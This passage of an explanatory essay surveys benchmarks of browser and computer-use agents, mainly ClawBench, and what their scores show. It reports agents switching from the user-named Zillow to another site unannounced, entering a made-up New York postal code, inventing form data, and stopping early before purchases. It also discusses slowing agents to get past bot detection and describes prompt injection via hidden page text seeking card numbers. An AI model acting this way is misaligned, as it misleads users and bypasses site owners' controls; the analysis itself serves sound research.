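The same project tested ten leading models on copying 250 new applications, and the results are relevant to Yu Su's argument that an agent has to infer the program hidden behind a screen. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an overall score of 58.1%, but it passed every programmatic test on only 2.8% of the applications. Agents were better at reproducing how a screen looks than how it responds when someone uses it. Copying an application completely is much harder than buying something through it, because a traveller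 has to discover that pressing Back resets the date but doesn't have to discover every other rule on the site.

Aggarwal and Welleck propose a much broader kind of transfer, from ordinary software to acting in physical surroundings. They entered the same agent, with the same prompt, in four computer-vision competitions whose tasks involved simulated buildings, 3D scans and videos. They call the results "sparks of evidence" that the skills carry over. But the agent ran on general-purpose Gemini models, so its success could have come from their broader training instead. Training a model further on interfaces alone, then testing it on law or mathematics, would better show whether the ability is general.

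### What people's scores can and can't show

Among people, skill with software clearly correlates with other abilities. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, included a test of "problem solving in technology-rich environments" in the first round of its adult skills survey in the 2010s. Adults did tasks in simulated email, web pages and spreadsheets, such as finding a job site that doesn't require a fee or registration. A small minority reached the highest level, and many adults didn't take the test because they had little experience with computers or preferred to answer on paper. People with strong reading and numeracy skills tended to do much better than those without them.

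This correlation doesn't show that errands on a screen draw on general intelligence, although a defender of the general explanation could cite it as evidence. It describes how people differ from one another. People who multiply quickly in their heads also tend to read well, partly because the two abilities have common causes, such as good schooling. But multiplying doesn't require reading, since a pocket calculator can do it without being able to read. The test also consisted largely of reading, so a poor reader would have struggled with it even if using the software took no other skill.

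The low scores are also a problem for the general explanation. Nearly all of these adults had general intelligence in the sense that matters for AI-completeness, since they could hold a job, raise children and learn new things. Yet many couldn't complete errands that a specialist model might now complete. General intelligence evidently isn't enough without practice, and someone who has never used email hasn't had that practice.

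People and agents also find different things hard. According to *OS-Omni*, people cope easily with small interface changes, unexpected dialog boxes and unsaved files, but they can be slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit, but they have trouble with crowded layouts and with confirming that a file was saved. A test designed to rank adults may therefore rank agents inaccurately. It would be more informative to give people and agents the same tasks with the same grader, as *OS-Omni* recommends, and to exclude runs that failed because the test software crashed.

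## Observations on live websites

Many of the websites in these benchmarks are replicas that researchers built for agents to use. Real sites require accounts, emailed codes and real payments, and they try to detect automated visitors. An agent that can buy a ticket on a replica may never reach a real rail company's payment page because of these obstacles, which have little to do with intelligence.

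### Everyday errands on 144 sites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Participants listed websites they used regularly and proposed tasks that involved submitting information. The researchers dropped tasks that only required looking something up, needed a phone code or government ID, or had effects the researchers couldn't safely block. A person then completed every remaining task, in a median time of under four and a half minutes.

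To avoid placing real orders, the researchers identified the one message to each site's server that would complete the purchase or submit the application. When an agent sends that message, the test software records its contents and blocks it. All earlier steps take place on the real site. In the human runs, the software blocked every final message without blocking any ordinary page loads.

Each agent received a fresh browser, an email address, a fake credit card and the personal details of an invented user, Alex Green. It could read a page's DOM and accessibility tree and click an element by its identifier, so precise aim didn't matter much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each run with the human run and marked it as a pass or a fail. Sonnet was also one of the eight models tested, but human graders gave it almost the same score (34.6%) as it gave itself.

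Sonnet 4.6 came first with 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%, and 68 of the tasks were not completed by any model. 机器之心 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, was still reporting the 33% figure in September, although the paper dates from April and much stronger models had since come out.

The scores imply about 215 passes across the eight models, but the software intercepted a final message in only 111 runs. So in at least 104 passing runs, the agent never sent the order or application. The rules allow a pass without sending it if, for example, the site requires a phone number that the agent doesn't have.

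### Why the agents failed

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled the causes. Some runs have more than one label.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bot detection | 8 |
| Stopping before the final submission | 7 |
| Getting stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Choosing the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeating actions on a page that keeps changing | 3 |
| Inventing information for a form | 2 |

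Bot detection and logins account for at most 13 of the 26 failures. If that share is typical, and if all those runs would otherwise have succeeded, removing the barriers would raise Sonnet's score to about 67%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of those runs might have failed anyway. In one "login" failure, on the grocery site Instacart, the agent entered an email address and then stopped.

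Zhang and colleagues interpret the seven early stops as hesitation before a consequential action. The hesitation may partly come from safety training. OpenAI advises agents to ask for confirmation right before a purchase, but ClawBench's instructions forbid asking. An agent that stops at the "Place order" button fails the test, though a user could finish the task with one click.

Other early stops may have been technical faults. In a purchase from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, the record ends after 173 seconds, while the agent was halfway through typing a street address. An agent stopping to avoid spending money would be more likely to stop at the payment button.

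GPT-5.4's low score is an even poorer measure of its ability to use websites. The model ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and in at least half of its runs the browser sent no web requests. The same model beat the human score on OSWorld's short tasks.

The grading also marks some correct actions as mistakes and some mistakes as successes. One task was to order a Big Mac and one 20-piece McNuggets from the delivery service DoorDash. The agent put a 20-piece box in the cart, but the researchers labelled this the wrong product, saying it should have been two boxes of ten. The run was still a failure, because the agent never placed a valid order. Another task was to get car insurance quotes from Insurify, which serves only the United States, for Alex Green, who lives in Toronto. When the site rejected his postal code, Qwen 3.5 entered one from New York and worked through about forty screens to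 get the quotes. Zhang and colleagues count this as a successful recovery, but Alex couldn't use those quotes in Toronto.

### Bot detection and logins

The original CAPTCHAs set a puzzle that programs couldn't solve, but newer checks often don't involve a puzzle. One such check stopped Sonnet on Zotero, a site for managing references. Sonnet described the check as invisible and said it rejected automated browsers.

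Sites can also detect agents by their behaviour. In ClawBench, agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and they clicked without moving a mouse. The people who completed the tasks used the same test environment, so the sites didn't block everyone who used it. But sites might also block a person who typed a hundred characters a second, however intelligent that person was.

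Developers could make agents type more slowly and move the pointer. But site owners use these checks to keep programs out, so whether agents should get past them is a question of permission rather than intelligence. The user could also log in and complete the check personally. This approach earns no credit on ClawBench, where the agent must attempt any CAPTCHA itself and fails if it doesn't solve it.

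An agent's response to being blocked by a site is a better test of its judgment. Zhang and colleagues asked GLM-5 to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, which required it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. GLM-5 recognised that it couldn't get through and went to a different rental site, even though the request named Zillow. It should have told the user about the problem instead.

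### Awkward controls and changing pages

Some pages are hard to operate even after the site lets the agent in. One task was to create a poll with four possible meeting times on the scheduling site Doodle. GPT-5.4 found that the cells of the weekly calendar had no stable controls it could use. It tried about a dozen workarounds in code and gave up. Qwen 3.5 switched to the monthly view, typed in the times and finished the task.

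Poorly labelled controls are common on the web, so an agent needs to be able to find another route. This takes some flexibility, but Doodle offered an easy alternative. Gemini 3 Flash failed the same task in a much simpler way. It added the word "Inner" to the name of a control about 108 times and got the same error message each time. A few lines of code in the harness could detect this repetition.

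Changing pages cause other problems. On Airbnb, Sonnet performed 1,204 actions before reaching the 30-minute limit. Sites also change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and vary by region, so two agents with the same task may face different pages. Small differences between live scores are therefore less meaningful than the same differences on a replica.

### What happens when agents know the site

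*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later reports that Sonnet 4.6's score on 152 of the ClawBench tasks rose from 32.9% to 68.4%, with no change to the model, when it was given short written notes made from records of earlier browsing. Each note explains when a procedure applies, what steps to take, how to recover from common problems and how to recognise that the task is finished. The notes omit screen positions and the answers to particular tasks.

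Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble with deciding where to go and when to stop than with clicking. In the desktop software experiment, by contrast, a written procedure helped GPT-5.4 complete only one more task out of 176. The difference would make sense if the model already knew the desktop programs but not the websites. The notes also describe what success looks like, which may prevent some early stops. However, if any of the notes came from runs of the same tasks, part of the gain comes from the agent having already seen the route.

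The result supports Yu Su's argument that each site has hidden rules, but suggests that an agent can learn many of them from a page of notes. Writing good notes may be harder. In a test on 30 WebArena tasks, a smaller agent with notes written by Sonnet reached 77%, close to the larger agent's 80%. Notes written by a weaker model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, hardly helped either agent. So a strong model might need to work out how a site operates only once, and cheaper models could then follow its notes.

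Results on ClawBench's second version, which has 130 newer tasks, are less encouraging. The best result in May 2026 was 24 completed tasks, or 18.5%. The agent sent the expected kind of final message in 63 tasks, but the AI judge approved the contents in only 24. Bot detection can't explain the other 39 failures, because the agent had reached the final step. It isn't clear which model achieved this result. NAIL-Group's *ClawBench* (2026) credits it to GLM-5.1, while TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* lists the same figures for a model called Owl Alpha. In a different harness, GLM-5.1 completed none of the tasks.

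Stronger models do much better on another set of live tasks. Browser Use, a company that makes browser agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of 100 tasks that included searching, filling in forms and combining information from several sites. Of the failures, 16 were wrong results and four were timeouts. The test cost $581. The 80% doesn't show how many of the orders and applications in ClawBench Fable 5 could complete, because the tasks are different.

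### Long tasks without logins

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) tested longer tasks on the live web but removed many of the access problems. The researchers recruited 248 people, who described tasks from their own browsing histories. They filtered these tasks for quality and login requirements, then had GPT-5.4 combine related ones into longer workflows. They added tasks that they wrote themselves or generated with AI, for a total of 200. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, including a real game at each, transport, accommodation and places to eat.

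An AI judge checks each task against about six requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 met all of them on 44.5% of tasks and had a partial score of 68.9%. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% and Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.0%.

GPT-5.4 therefore scored five times as high on the long tasks in *Odysseys* as on ClawBench's errands, which take a person a few minutes. Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same on both. If generally poor planning had caused GPT-5.4's failures on ClawBench, its score should have been lower on *Odysseys*. The two tests used different harnesses, and *Odysseys* involved creating far fewer accounts and making far fewer purchases.

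These differences also help explain why agents could score 98% on office work in a browser. That study gave partial credit and tested models that were months newer. The agents edited prepared files in familiar programs, where no shop or employer could refuse them access. Navigator n1.5's near-perfect score on Online-Mind2Web came from live sites, but Zhang and colleagues classify those tasks as read-only. Agents seem much more reliable at finding information and editing documents than at completing transactions with a company they have no account with. Testing the newest models on ClawBench would show how much of that gap remains.

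*Odysseys* also makes the user's wishes unusually clear. Its instructions average 272 words and name specific sites, price limits and other details. Writing instructions this detailed might take users longer than doing the tasks themselves.

### People judging agents on their own tasks

Computer Agent Arena comes closer to how people really phrase requests. Its users set tasks for two anonymous agents and chose the better one. Wang and colleagues collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents, mostly from 2025. Users judged about 52% of the runs by the two best agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be correct, compared with 37.4% for OpenAI's Operator.

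The votes produce a rating for each agent on a scale like the one used in chess. Claude Sonnet 4 was rated 103 points above Operator, so users would be expected to prefer it about 64% of the time.

Benchmark scores predicted these ratings poorly for some agents. CoACT-1 scored almost twice as high as Operator on OSWorld, but users rated the two about equally (CoACT-1 received only 110 votes). Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or misused it on users' own tasks. They also found that UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate interfaces, ranked higher on tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on tasks that didn't. This is some evidence that skill gained from interface training doesn't carry over fully to new tasks.

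The arena still differs from everyday use. Most of its users were paid participants who had to think of a task, and the agents worked on rented cloud computers rather than the users' own.

### Two case reports

Users' accounts show what errors look like to the person who has to fix them, but they can't give an error rate because people tend to write about striking results. In June 2025, the journalist Timothy Lee asked Operator to buy 16 groceries that he had ticked on an image of his shopping list. Lee (2025) writes in *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* that the agent included items he hadn't ticked, left out the Cheerios, and read the "(5)" after bananas as 15. After he corrected these mistakes, it found his local shop's website without trouble but put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart.

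On a second attempt, the site logged Operator out partway through. Lee logged it back in, but Operator then wrongly reported that some items weren't available for delivery. Filling the cart took over 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee did it himself in under four minutes. The errors he describes involve reading the list and keeping track of it, not aiming the mouse. Operator is now old, so its mistakes are mainly of historical interest.

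Fifteen months later, Leon Furze, an author and consultant who teaches courses on AI, argued in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved computer use "for the most part". He doesn't think these models have general intelligence. If he is right on both points, routine web tasks aren't AI-complete. Furze regularly uses an agent in his browser to update his website and course materials and do business administration. But he works with sites he knows well and is well placed to notice mistakes, so his experience is weaker evidence about unfamiliar sites.

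Kodandaram and colleagues' study of blind computer users gives a better idea of error rates in daily use because it counted both failures and successes, but its GPT-5 results are also old.

### Pages written to mislead

Some pages are deliberately made difficult to use. A travel site may preselect insurance or make the refundable fare hard to find. Designs like these, called dark patterns, also work on people, and an agent can avoid many of them by comparing the final basket with the request. Other pages contain text aimed at the agent, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's card number to another address. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's text in one input.

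For many errands, the agent must follow instructions that it finds on a page, so it cannot defend against fraud by treating only the user's words as orders and everything on a page as information. In the expense-claim task in OSWorld 2.0, these instructions include the company's guidelines and an email that arrives midway. A fraudster could send an email that looks much the same. The agent then has to judge who wrote the message, whether that person has authority over the claim, and whether the user would want the change. In the hardest cases, this takes a broad understanding of people and organisations.

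Developers can limit the damage without giving the agent that understanding. A harness can block payments to unfamiliar recipients, keep card details away from the model, or require the user's approval before anything leaves the computer. These rules can prevent theft, but they don't help the agent decide whether to believe an email about a changed allowance. People also fall for fraudulent emails, so falling for some tricks doesn't show that an agent lacks general intelligence.
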